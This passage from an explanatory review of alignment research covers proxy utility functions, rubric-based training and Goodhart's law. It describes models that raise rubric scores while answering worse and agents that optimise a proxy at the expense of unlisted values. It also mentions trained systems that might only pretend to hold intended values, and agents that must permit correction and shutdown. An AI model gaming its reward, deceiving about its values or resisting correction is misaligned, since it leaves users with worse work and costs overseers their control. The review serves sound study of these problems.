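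About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The pattern fits the model of omitted features, though the unlisted qualities stayed well above their lowest possible values. The evidence linking the decline to the make-up of the rubrics is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting.

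*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal but traced part of it to how the marks were added up. Training raised a small model's score on medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Under a simple sum, an answer can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy advice. When the researchers kept the criteria's wording but gave credit only for whole groups met together, they recovered about a third of the loss, so omission doesn't explain all of the harm. In writing tasks, judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model, so an incomplete proxy can also be good enough at the level of optimisation in these experiments.

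### Changing the function along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them. In one, the agent has to keep every unmentioned feature at its present value. The designers use u as the proxy û, with those values filled in, so every gain in û is an equal gain in u. Starting from (3, 3) in Neth's example, the agent could raise u to 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. But it would have to hold constant many features that nobody has listed.

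The other remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the agent a new proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the agent could ruin an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain before the next check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent wastes no resources, so it lowers an unmentioned feature only to raise one in the proxy. For each proxy, the person chooses the features with the highest sensitivity, those where a small amount of extra resources adds the most true utility. Then, as long as the world stays close to its state at the last check, any change that increases û also increases u.

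At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a little more beauty takes a quarter of the resources that the same amount of happiness does, so beauty is four times as sensitive. The person therefore makes beauty, y, the proxy, and the agent moves along the edge of the feasible set to (3.32, 3.32), raising u from 6 to 6.64. The two sensitivities are equal there, and the person must stop the agent. Otherwise it continues through (2, 4), where u is back to 6, to (0, 4.25), where u is 4.25.

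Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the proxy contains the most sensitive and least sensitive features, and the agent keeps all the others constant. If Compactness holds, returns never increase and marginal costs never fall, the process converges to the best feasible state. Every result that relies on a changing proxy requires the agent to let people change it. If the agent doesn't hold the other features constant, it must also change the world slowly enough that little changes between checks.

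Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements these methods require. To find the most sensitive features, a person must be able to measure every feature and know how u responds to each. In a world with two features, a person only needs to know which one matters more at the margin, which is much easier than writing down u. But the requirement grows with the number of features, and nobody can rank a feature they haven't thought of. Neth's own proposal, to stop once things get worse, requires less information.

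People revise incomplete instructions in practice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward design to contracts that the parties know to be incomplete and expect to renegotiate as they learn more. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a method that adds new penalties during training as the model finds loopholes in its rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) explains another method, Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step so that the model never optimises the same rubric twice. Dropping criteria can't protect a quality that none of them covers, while adding penalties can do so only after someone or something has detected the problem.

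### Neth's dilemma

Applying decision theory requires choosing a utility function to maximise, and Neth argues that both broad and narrow functions have serious problems. A broad function depends on as many features of the world as people's values do, so nobody can write it down and use it. A narrow function, such as money or a country's economic output, is easy to write down, but it leaves out things that matter, so maximising it eventually does harm. Requiring only that an agent's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions doesn't help, because an AI that killed everyone could meet them.

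Wang and Huang give a reason to expect that broad functions will become harder to write as agents become more capable. If any two of an agent's tools can interact in a way that affects the quality of its work, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 aspects to evaluate, and one with 100 tools has at least 5,050. Designers whose effort grows only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of these aspects. The argument assumes that each interaction needs its own check, but one check on the final result might cover many.

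Someone who wants only an improvement on the status quo may have an option between the two sides of the dilemma. Their function doesn't need to include everything of value, only every feature whose complete loss would outweigh all possible gains elsewhere, and that list could be much shorter. But nobody knows how long it is, and people may forget the very features they have never had to live without. Even a function that included the whole list could still make the wrong trade-offs between its features.

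## How close to our values the function has to be

A function that includes everything people value but weighs some of it wrongly may still have an acceptable optimum. If û is within ε of u for every available outcome, maximising û loses at most 2ε of true utility, by the bound derived earlier. In the worst case, û underrates the best outcome by ε and overrates the one chosen by ε.

This reasoning applies the limit on error to only two outcomes, the best one and the one the agent picks. The proxy could underrate a million mediocre outcomes without harm. The dangerous errors are large overestimates of bad outcomes.

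By the same reasoning, if û scores any outcome B at least as high as another outcome A, then B is at most 2ε worse than A by the true function. An agent that starts from the status quo and only ever raises û therefore can't make things more than 2ε worse. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a version for agents that collect rewards over time. The largest gap between two reward functions limits how differently they can value any strategy, which in turn limits the regret, the true value lost by following the wrong function. Small errors can add up, however. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the weights add up to 100, so an error of 0.001 per step can become 0.1 overall.

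Two functions can also differ in ways that don't matter. Doubling every score, for example, changes no decision. A family of distance measures called STARC metrics ignores such differences. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a scale on which 0 means that two functions rank strategies in the same order and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of functions lie well between these extremes, and their rankings are largely unrelated. *STARC* (2023) proves that the distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so optimising one function in place of another can't cause a large loss if the two are close, but must cause one in some case if they are far apart. A function picked at random is therefore likely to be a poor proxy. However, a designer can't calculate how far û is from u without being able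 to write u down.

### Functions that are nearly right and still catastrophic

Designers can test û on examples, which shows how often it is wrong but not how large its errors are on other cases. Cross and colleagues study what such tests can rule out. In their model, researchers train an agent, check that its function û is similar enough to u, and then let the agent optimise the world.

They define an optimiser as any rule that takes a function, a starting distribution that gives every outcome some chance, and an optimising power k, and returns a new distribution. It must meet four conditions:

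- At zero power, the distribution doesn't change.
- The average score never falls as k rises.
- As k grows without limit, the chance of scoring above any level short of the maximum approaches 100%.
- As k grows without limit, the average score approaches the maximum.

The last two conditions are equivalent if scores have upper and lower limits. Without an upper limit, an agent could keep raising its average score by putting a tiny probability on ever more valuable outcomes while almost certainly producing a worthless one. The Boltzmann optimiser and an agent that jumps straight to the optimum both meet all four conditions.

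A function û is η-catastrophic if optimising it eventually brings the average u down to η or below, for every starting distribution and every optimiser. Someone could set η at the lowest level they would accept. If η is the lowest value u takes, Cross and colleagues call û "catastrophic".

The result assumes a finite set of outcomes and a test that limits how often û and u disagree about an outcome picked at random. If u gives no outcome the maximum score of 1, a function that leads a strong optimiser to the worst outcome can pass any test that allows even one disagreement. The proof uses a function that equals u everywhere except at the worst outcome, where it equals 1. In the railway junction example, û is right about three settings of the switches and wrong only about the crash. With ten switches, a function could be right about 1,023 of the 1,024 settings and still lead a strong optimiser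 to the worst one. This is consistent with the 2ε bound because the error at the crash is 1.0, the largest the scale allows.

It takes more errors to make û catastrophic if u rates some outcomes as perfect, with a value of 1. If u takes at least three different values, a catastrophic û must underrate every perfect outcome and overrate the worst one. With 100 perfect outcomes out of 1,024, it must be wrong about 101, or nearly 10%. Cross and colleagues infer that people who are satisfied with more outcomes can tolerate more errors. But this threshold depends partly on their strict definition, which counts û as catastrophic only if every agent that optimises it ends badly. A function that correctly gives 1 to all the perfect outcomes but also gives 1 to the worst outcome contains a single error. An agent that broke the tie at random would usually reach a perfect outcome, but one that happened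 to prefer the worst outcome would end badly.

Outcomes often vary by degrees, so Cross and colleagues also consider a world described by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Both u and û are continuous and reach 0 and 1 somewhere. The researchers sample outcomes from a spread-out distribution and require that û and u rarely differ by more than a tolerance α. However small the tolerance and the permitted failure rate, some catastrophic function still meets this requirement.

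Suppose α is 0.1. One can build such a function in two steps:

1. Copy u, but replace any value above 0.95 with 0.95 and any value below 0.05 with 0.05. These changes stay within the tolerance.
2. Add a thin spike at the worst outcome, where û climbs to 1, and a thin dip at some other outcome, where it falls to 0. The dip only keeps û on the required scale.

The spike is now the only place where û exceeds 0.95, so a strong enough optimiser ends up at the spike's tip, where u is 0. We can make the spike and the dip so thin that a test is as unlikely as we like to land in either.

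In a world with many dimensions, tests can miss even a wide spike. A region that covers half of the range in each of 100 dimensions fills less than one part in 10^30 of the space, so evenly spread random tests would almost never land in it. If we knew that the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that every outcome lay within a distance r of a tested one, the error could not exceed α + Lr anywhere, and the 2ε bound would apply again. But the number of tests needed to keep r small grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

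Knowing the worst outcome and testing the proxy on it every time helps only a little. The proxy must then be roughly right about that outcome, but it can spike at an outcome right beside it. Optimising the proxy can therefore still bring u arbitrarily close to its minimum.

### The right values with the wrong weights

Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that cares about every attribute people care about, and always prefers more of each, but trades them off differently. They call its function a tradeoff proxy. Its optimum lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. If the possible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

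Suppose u is 2a + b and û is a + 2b, where neither attribute can fall below zero. The loss depends on the shape of the frontier:

| | Straight frontier, a + b = 10 | Round frontier, a² + b² = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible u | 20 | 22.4 |
| u at the optimum of û | 10 | 17.9 |
| Lowest u on the frontier | 10 | 10 |

With these weights, the agent loses half of the possible utility on the straight frontier and a fifth on the round one. Some other tradeoff proxy would lead to the bottom row even on the round frontier. If the worst state on the frontier is acceptable, the weights don't have to be right. But frontiers often include states where one attribute has fallen to zero.

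For a tradeoff proxy to lead to the worst possible state, that state must be on the frontier. Any possible state that is worse than it in some attributes must then be better in others. Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus with such a point at one corner but don't consider the shape very natural. They find the safest shapes, those where no tradeoff proxy does any harm, equally unnatural. An example is a world where one state is best in every attribute.

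All of these theorems show that catastrophic functions exist, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues call the function with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strict test, most natural proxies would be well aligned. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, they would need a probability distribution over the functions that training might produce. There is some evidence that trained networks favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language it is written in, so one can make any particular function as probable or improbable as one likes by choosing the language.

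### Whether learned functions have such errors

Grace treats closeness as an open quantitative question. Different people would probably have somewhat different values even after long reflection, so human values occupy a region of possible values. One person might also arrive at different places in that region, depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell inside that region, the future would be no worse in expectation than one decided by other people. Grace also describes a larger region of values within which incentives can keep an agent from doing harm, as laws and reputations do for most people who would otherwise do it. This larger region is probably smaller for more capable agents.

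Yudkowsky's examples, such as a mind without boredom, remove one component of value completely. Grace replies that they show little about smaller changes, and she can't describe any slight difference that would be disastrous. It is hard to see why a future would be worthless because the agent that shaped it had a slightly different concept of justice, or valued satisfaction a little too much relative to joy. But Yudkowsky has also made a claim about smaller changes. Carlsmith quotes him as arguing that if someone had an exact thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting world would fall rapidly.

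Grace describes two ways learned values could differ from the intended ones. First, a finite set of examples leaves room for error, though more data reduces it. Second, training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values, in which case its real values could be almost anything. The second problem is a failure to transfer the function into the system, unlike the first, which is an error in the function itself.

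Critics answer the comparison with learned faces by asking what the most face-like image would be. When people search for the image that makes a network respond most strongly, they often get noise and unrecognisable patterns. Defenders point out that a face generator produces an ordinary face when asked for the image at the centre of its range, but that image is a typical face rather than the one a strong search for the highest score would find. Similarly, a model can learn to write typical essays, but searching all possible essays for the best one requires a judge of quality that is reliable even for essays unlike any that people have written.

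Some critics also object that "a small difference" has no meaning until someone chooses a way to measure it. Two futures that seem nearly alike to people may be far apart in a machine's internal representation, and vice versa. With the spike, for example, û is almost identical to u if we measure how often they differ, but very different if we measure the largest gap between them.

Another dispute is about how much confidence a designer needs. One side compares AI to the world's largest bridge, which no engineer would build merely because earlier bridges of the same design had stayed up. The other side replies that if the function is good enough, the outcome will be good whether or not anyone verified it beforehand. That is true, but a designer who must choose a function once needs grounds for thinking it is good enough. How strong those grounds must be depends on what will happen if nobody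 builds the agent.

### What differences between people suggest

Human disagreement can test the fragility argument, because people already have slightly different values. Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then end at opposite sides of the map. Nearly every system forbids stealing from the poor, but when taken to extremes, one requires a universe of blissful rats and another endless songs of praise to God.

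Even people who share a moral theory might want different futures. Utilitarians who want to maximise pleasure could disagree slightly about what the perfect pleasure is, and each group would then regard the others' ideal universe as a waste. Carlsmith also notes that a decent number of people endorse the futures that Yudkowsky treats as worthless, such as one that repeats an optimal experience forever. People might converge if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

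Carlsmith suggests that if the argument fails between people, this may show how far it also fails between people and various kinds of AI. Intuitions about the human case are an imperfect test, though, because no person has ever optimised the whole world. People get along partly because laws, rivals and limited power prevent any one of them from doing so. Carlsmith thinks much of the problem comes from imagining a single agent without such checks.

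### When a near miss does little harm

The amount of optimisation needed to make two utility functions diverge depends on how similar they are. An agent that wants only paperclips will produce little that people value even if it doesn't try very hard. By contrast, an agent that maximises total well-being and one that maximises average well-being agree about every choice that leaves the number of people unchanged, and diverge when they can create vast numbers of new people. An AI with slightly odd concepts of honesty and helpfulness might behave well until it could create situations where the oddities matter. Nobody has worked out how much optimisation it takes for a given difference in values to cause divergence.

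Curvature can be used to estimate the effect of small errors. Near the highest point of a smooth utility function, moving a distance d away from that point lowers utility by about ½λd², where λ is the curvature in that direction. Curvature is high in directions where people care a lot about small changes. If the agent can move only in directions where curvature is low, every state it can reach nearby is almost as good as the best.

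Suppose û equals u plus a slight tilt, so that each unit of movement in some direction adds an extra g to the score. The optimum of û is then g/λ away from the true one, and the loss is g²/(2λ). For a tilt of 0.1:

| Curvature λ | How far the optimum moves | Loss of true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 |

Halving the tilt reduces the loss to a quarter, so small errors do little harm on a well-rounded hill. On a nearly flat one, the same tilt moves the optimum a long way and causes a larger total loss, unless something limits how far the agent can go. The model also becomes less reliable with distance from the peak, since the hill may not keep its shape. It covers the loss from slightly wrong weights but not large isolated errors, such as a spike elsewhere on the map.

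Even extreme optimisation for one set of values can produce outcomes that are acceptable by another. An agent that wants at least one paperclip can make it and leave the rest of the universe alone, so someone who values human flourishing would lose almost nothing. People who mainly want to prevent suffering could accept most alien futures, since a universe of paperclips, for example, contains no suffering. This acceptance need not be mutual. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible gets almost nothing from a world run by an agent that stops after making one.

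An agent may also have some concern for what others value. Suppose it divides all resources between its own project and ours, each project is worth the square root of the resources it gets, and the agent gives our project a tenth of the weight of its own. It will then spend about 1% of the resources on our project, giving us about 10% of the utility we would get from all of them. If our project needs only 1% of the resources to be complete, we lose almost nothing. But if both projects have constant returns, the agent spends everything on its own. The concern must also be for what we actually value, because an agent that optimises a mistaken version of our project recreates the same problem with û and u.

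### Wrong weights on a shopping trip

We can calculate the loss from wrong weights exactly in a toy model of shopping. An agent divides a household's budget among several goods. The household's utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the amounts bought, with one weight for each good and the weights adding up to 1. The logarithms give every good diminishing returns. The best plan is to spend a share of the budget on each good equal to its weight, whatever the prices are.

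An agent with the wrong weights spends in proportion to those weights. If both sets of weights are treated as probabilities, the loss is the KL divergence of the true weights from the estimated ones, using natural logarithms. The table shows the loss for two goods whose true weights are equal. Its last column gives the budget cut that would do the same harm to a household whose agent had the right weights.

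| Estimated weight of the first good | Lost utility | Equivalent cut in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 0 | None |
| 40% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.51 | 40% |
| 1% | 1.61 | 80% |
| 0.01% | 3.91 | 98% |
| 0% | Unlimited | The whole budget |

Moderate errors cause little loss, as the curvature model predicts, but the loss grows without limit as the estimated weight of a good approaches zero. The weight is zero if the designers forget the good completely. The loss is unlimited because having none of a good is infinitely bad under logarithmic utility. With square roots in place of logarithms, forgetting one of the two goods would reduce utility by only 29% from its maximum.

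Researchers simulated this model with random weights and random errors in the agent's estimates of them. They measured the errors by σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio of the estimated weight to the true weight. A typical estimate is off by a factor of about 2.7 at σ = 1 and about 20 at σ = 3. The agent used its estimates to rank 1,000 random ways of dividing the budget.

At σ = 1, average true utility rose with rank, so choosing the top option was best on average despite fairly large errors. The average was about −50 for the option ranked 200th from the bottom and about −37 for the one ranked highest. At σ = 3, true utility rose until about the 950th option, at the 95th percentile, and then fell sharply, so an agent would have done better to choose that option than the one it ranked highest. With errors that large, the estimates often put nearly all the weight on a few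 goods, and the top options probably neglect the rest. The reversal was stronger when there were fewer goods and when their true weights were more alike. An agent that knew how large its errors tended to be, and corrected for them, should be able to avoid the reversal.

In a related simulation, the agent had no estimates of the weights and had to infer the utility function from a person's ranking of 20 example outcomes. Five quantities described each outcome, and the person's judgements contained a little random error. The agent fitted a function to the ranking and used it to choose among 1,000 new outcomes. Its choice was among the true best 100 in about a quarter of 100 runs, compared with a tenth for a random choice. But it was among the worst 200 in roughly another quarter, compared with a fifth by chance. The agent clearly picked top outcomes more often than chance would, but 100 runs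 are too few to show that it also picked terrible ones more often. It had very little to learn from, since it had only 20 ranked examples and a polynomial that is cubic in each of five quantities has 1,024 coefficients.

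## How much information a safe function requires

A ranking of 20 outcomes carries at most about 61 bits of information, because 20 items have about 2^61 possible orders. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask how many bits about u a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to maximise it without catastrophe. They find that, under certain assumptions, a proxy that conveys too few bits about u leads to a catastrophic outcome on average. Their result applies however the proxy is chosen, whereas the theorems of Cross and colleagues concern a test of closeness to u, which some catastrophic functions can pass.

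### The bound

The result applies to consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes. It doesn't cover objectives that score the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. True utility lies between −1 and 1.

Catastrophe again means that the average u falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the contemporary value, which the best uninformed strategy achieves. The lower is the primordial value, the average u when a fully informed agent maximises the best function that contains no information about u. The theorem also uses the expected attainability of an outcome, which is the chance that an agent that knows its environment would succeed in producing the outcome if it tried, averaged over all the environments it might face.

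Let T be the threshold and p the highest expected attainability of any outcome. Let B be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of u among the outcomes that produce it. Theorem 1 states that if the average u is at least T, then

bits about u in û ≥ (1/p) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))].

The part in square brackets, the KL factor, is the KL divergence of a coin that lands heads with probability T from one that lands heads with probability B. The left-hand side is the mutual information between u and û, which measures how much someone who sees û learns about u. A k-bit message from the designer to the agent conveys at most k bits about u, so the bound is also a minimum length for the message. Meeting this minimum does not guarantee that the function is safe.

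### Why the two factors multiply

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a simple special case. Each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being safe (u = 1) and is otherwise unsafe (u = 0). Each outcome is also assigned at random to one of a billion groups. One group is then picked at random, and the agent can reach only the outcomes in it, so each outcome has an attainability of one in a billion. The designer must fix û before learning which group was picked. The agent knows the group and chooses the outcome in it with the highest û.

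If û contains no information about u, the agent's choice is safe one time in a thousand. Raising that to one time in two takes about 4 bits of information about the outcomes in the group. Those bits don't help with any other group, because the outcomes are independent. Since chance could pick any group, the designer needs about 4 bits for each of the billion groups. Concentrating on some groups doesn't reduce the total. The KL factor is convex, so uneven success rates require at least as much information as even ones with the same average.

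The function therefore works like a contingency plan. If the agent went down a list of safe outcomes until it found one it could reach, it would try about 1/p outcomes on average.

Random behaviour does well in this case because Marklund and colleagues assume that safe strategies are more common than safe outcomes. For example, the untrained robot just falls over, while most of the ways a capable agent could rearrange the world would be much worse.

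### Half a gigabyte or a billion terabytes

With a threshold of 0.5, a B of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a billion, the KL factor is 3.98 bits and the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The table shows the effect of changing one input.

| Threshold T | Value B of optimising an unrelated function | Highest attainability p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | One in a billion | 4 billion bits (0.5 gigabytes) |
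| 0.9 | 0.001 | One in a billion | 8.5 billion bits (1.1 gigabytes) |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | One in a billion | 9 billion bits (1.1 gigabytes) |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | One in a million | 4 million bits (0.5 megabytes) |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | One in 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 bits (500 terabytes) |

Attainability affects the bound most, because the bound is inversely proportional to it. The bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/B, so making B a thousand times smaller roughly doubles the bound.

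Half a gigabyte is easy to store but harder to collect. A choice between two alternatives conveys at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such choices would need at least 4 billion of them. At ten seconds each, that is a year's work for about 5,500 people. This would be expensive but possible, and written descriptions can convey more information per minute.

Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome here is the whole record of future prompts, data and test logs, and they suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes. Each record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of them. A billion records of one terabyte each total 10^21 bytes, two trillion times half a gigabyte.

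Most of the gap between the two cases comes from the KL factor, which is 4 bits in one and terabytes in the other. But the KL factor depends on how many bits it takes to identify a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to write one out. A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), describes a world in the building game Minecraft with a billion cells, each containing one of 440 kinds of block. Writing out one state of this world takes 1.1 gigabytes. If a good city requires specific blocks in a million cells and the rest can contain anything, identifying a good state takes a thousandth as much information. If many different cities would be acceptable, it takes even less.

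For the KL factor to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, B would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit. Good outcomes could be that rare among all possible records, since most strings are gibberish. But the length of the records doesn't establish that they are, because much of the content may be detail that nobody cares about. The coding-agent estimate therefore needs a separate argument that safe outcomes are that rare.

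Someone estimating the inputs could choose the threshold and measure how well things go at present. To estimate B, they could train agents on random functions in a simulation and have people rate the results. Suppose every result is worth either 1 or 0, and a thousand runs produce nothing worth 1. The chance of a good result is then probably below about 0.003, which puts B below about 0.03 once half the standard deviation is added. But the runs couldn't distinguish a B of one in a million from one with trillions of zeros after the decimal point. Attainability is harder to estimate because it depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If every log also recorded a random digit that nobody cares about, each outcome would be a tenth as attainable and the bound would be ten times higher, because Theorem 1 treats the ten versions of each log as unrelated outcomes.

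### Values with structure

Of Theorem 1's assumptions, this independence between outcomes fits human values worst. Someone who learns that a designer hates a blackout on Tuesday can infer that the designer would also hate one on Wednesday, but the assumption rules out that inference.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives a related result about learning from preferences. Suppose that, for a set of answer pairs, every way of choosing the better answer in each pair fits some reward function under consideration. Knowing the preferences on some pairs then doesn't help predict the others, and in the proof's construction an agent is wrong half the time on a pair it hasn't seen. If such sets can be arbitrarily large, no method can reliably learn the right function. This is the case when utilities are fully independent, but it need not be when values have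 enough structure.

Marklund and colleagues allow for some structure in Theorem 2 by sorting the outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same u, and the values of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but p is now the highest expected attainability of a whole cell, meaning the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in it. This solves the problem of the random digit, because all ten versions of a log belong to the same cell.

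They argue that the bound may stay just as high. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no more attainable than any one of its outcomes. But if a cell contained a billion outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a billion, the agent would have a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one. With the other inputs unchanged, the bound would fall from 4 billion bits to about 6.

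Which of these is closer to the truth depends on whether outcomes that people value equally are either all achievable or all unachievable. Often they are not, since people might be equally happy with a cancer cure based on any of a thousand drugs, and if one drug fails another may work. Similarly, "the grid keeps running as it does now" covers a vast number of possible logs, and an agent could nearly always bring about one of them by doing nothing.

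Theorem 2 therefore addresses only part of the worry about structure. Its cells are still independent, whereas real values seem to follow patterns that connect them. If u were a weighted sum of ten known features, ten weights of 10 bits each would determine it for every possible outcome, and neither theorem would apply. Even the thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness that Yudkowsky mentions would be only 8,000 bits. The features could take many bits to define, however, since a designer would have to explain what counts as friendship, for example, in terms the agent can apply to outcomes nobody has imagined. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

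### Information already in the world

Theorem 1 also assumes that u is independent of what the agent can attain, so the set of reachable outcomes gives no clue to which ones are good. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues give three reasons why the way the world actually goes does contain such clues: people have already improved their surroundings, they will go on doing so, and evolution has fitted their needs to the conditions on Earth. For example, the air contains the oxygen people need, though nobody chose its level.

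If outcomes close to the present are easy to reach and better than average, a short rule such as "keep conditions as you found them" may convey a lot about u. The designer doesn't have to describe those conditions, because the agent can observe them. This may be enough for someone who wants only to avoid disaster, but it doesn't help an agent judge a radically new future, where a consequentialist objective was supposed to be most useful.

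The later paper also changes the definition of catastrophe. The old definition relied on what an agent with an unrelated goal would probably do, and Marklund and colleagues now consider it a problem that this isn't obvious. They replace contemporary value with baseline value, the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent. They replace primordial value with orthogonal value, the value of the course of events that has the shortest possible description among those unrelated to the designer's preferences. In Minecraft, filling every cell at random takes a program of about 12 symbols, and no program that short could describe a city. In a small grid world where a person keeps moving towards a favourite square, baseline value is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that averages 3.9 has removed half of the difference between them.

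This change makes little difference to Theorem 1. When utilities are independent draws from one distribution, any outcome chosen without information about u has the same average value, whether it comes from optimising an unrelated function or from a short random program. The theorem seems to have had no independent reply yet.

### Supplying the information later

The billionfold multiplier arises because the designer must prepare for every group of outcomes in advance. In the special case, a designer who could wait until chance had picked the group would need only about 4 bits. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating û continually. The designer can correct the agent after watching what it does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from the environment what people want.

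There is some evidence that such updating saves information. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated a reward model as people chose between a language model's answers, and selected comparisons partly by how uncertain the reward model was. They needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a method that used 200,000 collected in advance, and they extrapolate that a million would match a billion. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, direct questions at the uncertainties that matter most for improving the agent's behaviour. In a simplified model, they prove that the total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is reassuring if the agent can recover from early mistakes, but it offers little protection against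 an irreversible one.

More choices also don't always provide more information about u. People may prefer a situation because it leads to something good, and a standard learning method can wrongly treat that situation as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in its main example, even slight confusion of means with ends causes severe misalignment. The bound counts only bits about u, so a huge set of choices could still fall short of it.

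### A crude proxy with a limited optimiser

A designer who cannot supply that many bits can instead limit how strongly the agent optimises. In Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, the agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed strategies. It then shifts probability towards strategies with a high û, subject to a penalty equal to the KL divergence from its starting distribution. A number λ sets the weight of û relative to the penalty. For any limit on the information in û, however small, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give an average u above the contemporary value. The theorem requires finite sets of strategies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting strategies differ in true value.

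The proof uses a proxy, û, equal to a small multiple of u plus random noise. A smaller multiple means û contains fewer bits of information about u. Because the noise is as likely to favour a bad strategy as a good one, a very small shift towards high û increases u on average. Average u initially rises at a rate equal to the multiple times the variance of u among the starting strategies. For example, if two equally likely strategies lead to outcomes worth 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With a multiple of 0.1, average u starts at 0.5 and initially rises by 0.001 per unit of λ.

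The improvement can therefore be tiny, and the theorem gives no method for finding a suitable λ. It also guarantees only that some crude proxy works. The proof uses a proxy whose errors are unrelated to u, but a real proxy may systematically favour bad strategies, in which case even slight optimisation can do harm.

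## When more optimisation helps and when it does harm

Whether stronger optimisation of a crude proxy helps or does harm depends largely on how common very large errors are. The proxy can be written as û = u + X, where u is the true utility and X is the error. In this model, an agent picks the option with the highest û.

### Half the gain, or almost none

Suppose u and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then, on average, half of any gain in û is a real gain in u. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the general rule that u's share of the gain is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. On average, the top scorer among 1,000 options has a û of 4.6 and a u of 2.3, and the top scorer among a million has a û of 6.9 and a u of 3.4. Searching more options therefore improves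 the outcome on average, even though u remains below û.

Now suppose large errors are more common. Let X have a probability density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², which also gives it a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average u of options with a given score.

| Proxy score û | Average u if errors are normal | Average u if large errors are more common |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
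| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

In the last column, average u peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls back towards 0, the average of all options, because error accounts for almost all of an extreme score. A score of 10, for example, could come from u = 5 and an error X of 5, or from u = 0 and an error of 10. The second is far more likely, because an error of 10 is only about 15 times rarer than an error of 5, while a u of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than a u of 0.

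A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Otherwise its tail is light. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while power laws, where the chance shrinks like 1/x³ for example, have heavy ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a finite set of options can't have a heavy tail in this strict sense, because its scores have a maximum. They treat it as heavy-tailed in practice if the scores get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the corresponding danger is a rare error almost as large as the scale, such as the spike that Cross and colleagues construct.

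### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once someone optimises it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional:** choosing options for their high û also selects for error, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone.
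- **Extremal:** very high values of û occur in situations unlike those where people observed the link between û and u.
- **Causal:** someone acts on û in a way that bypasses its link with u, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them more.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

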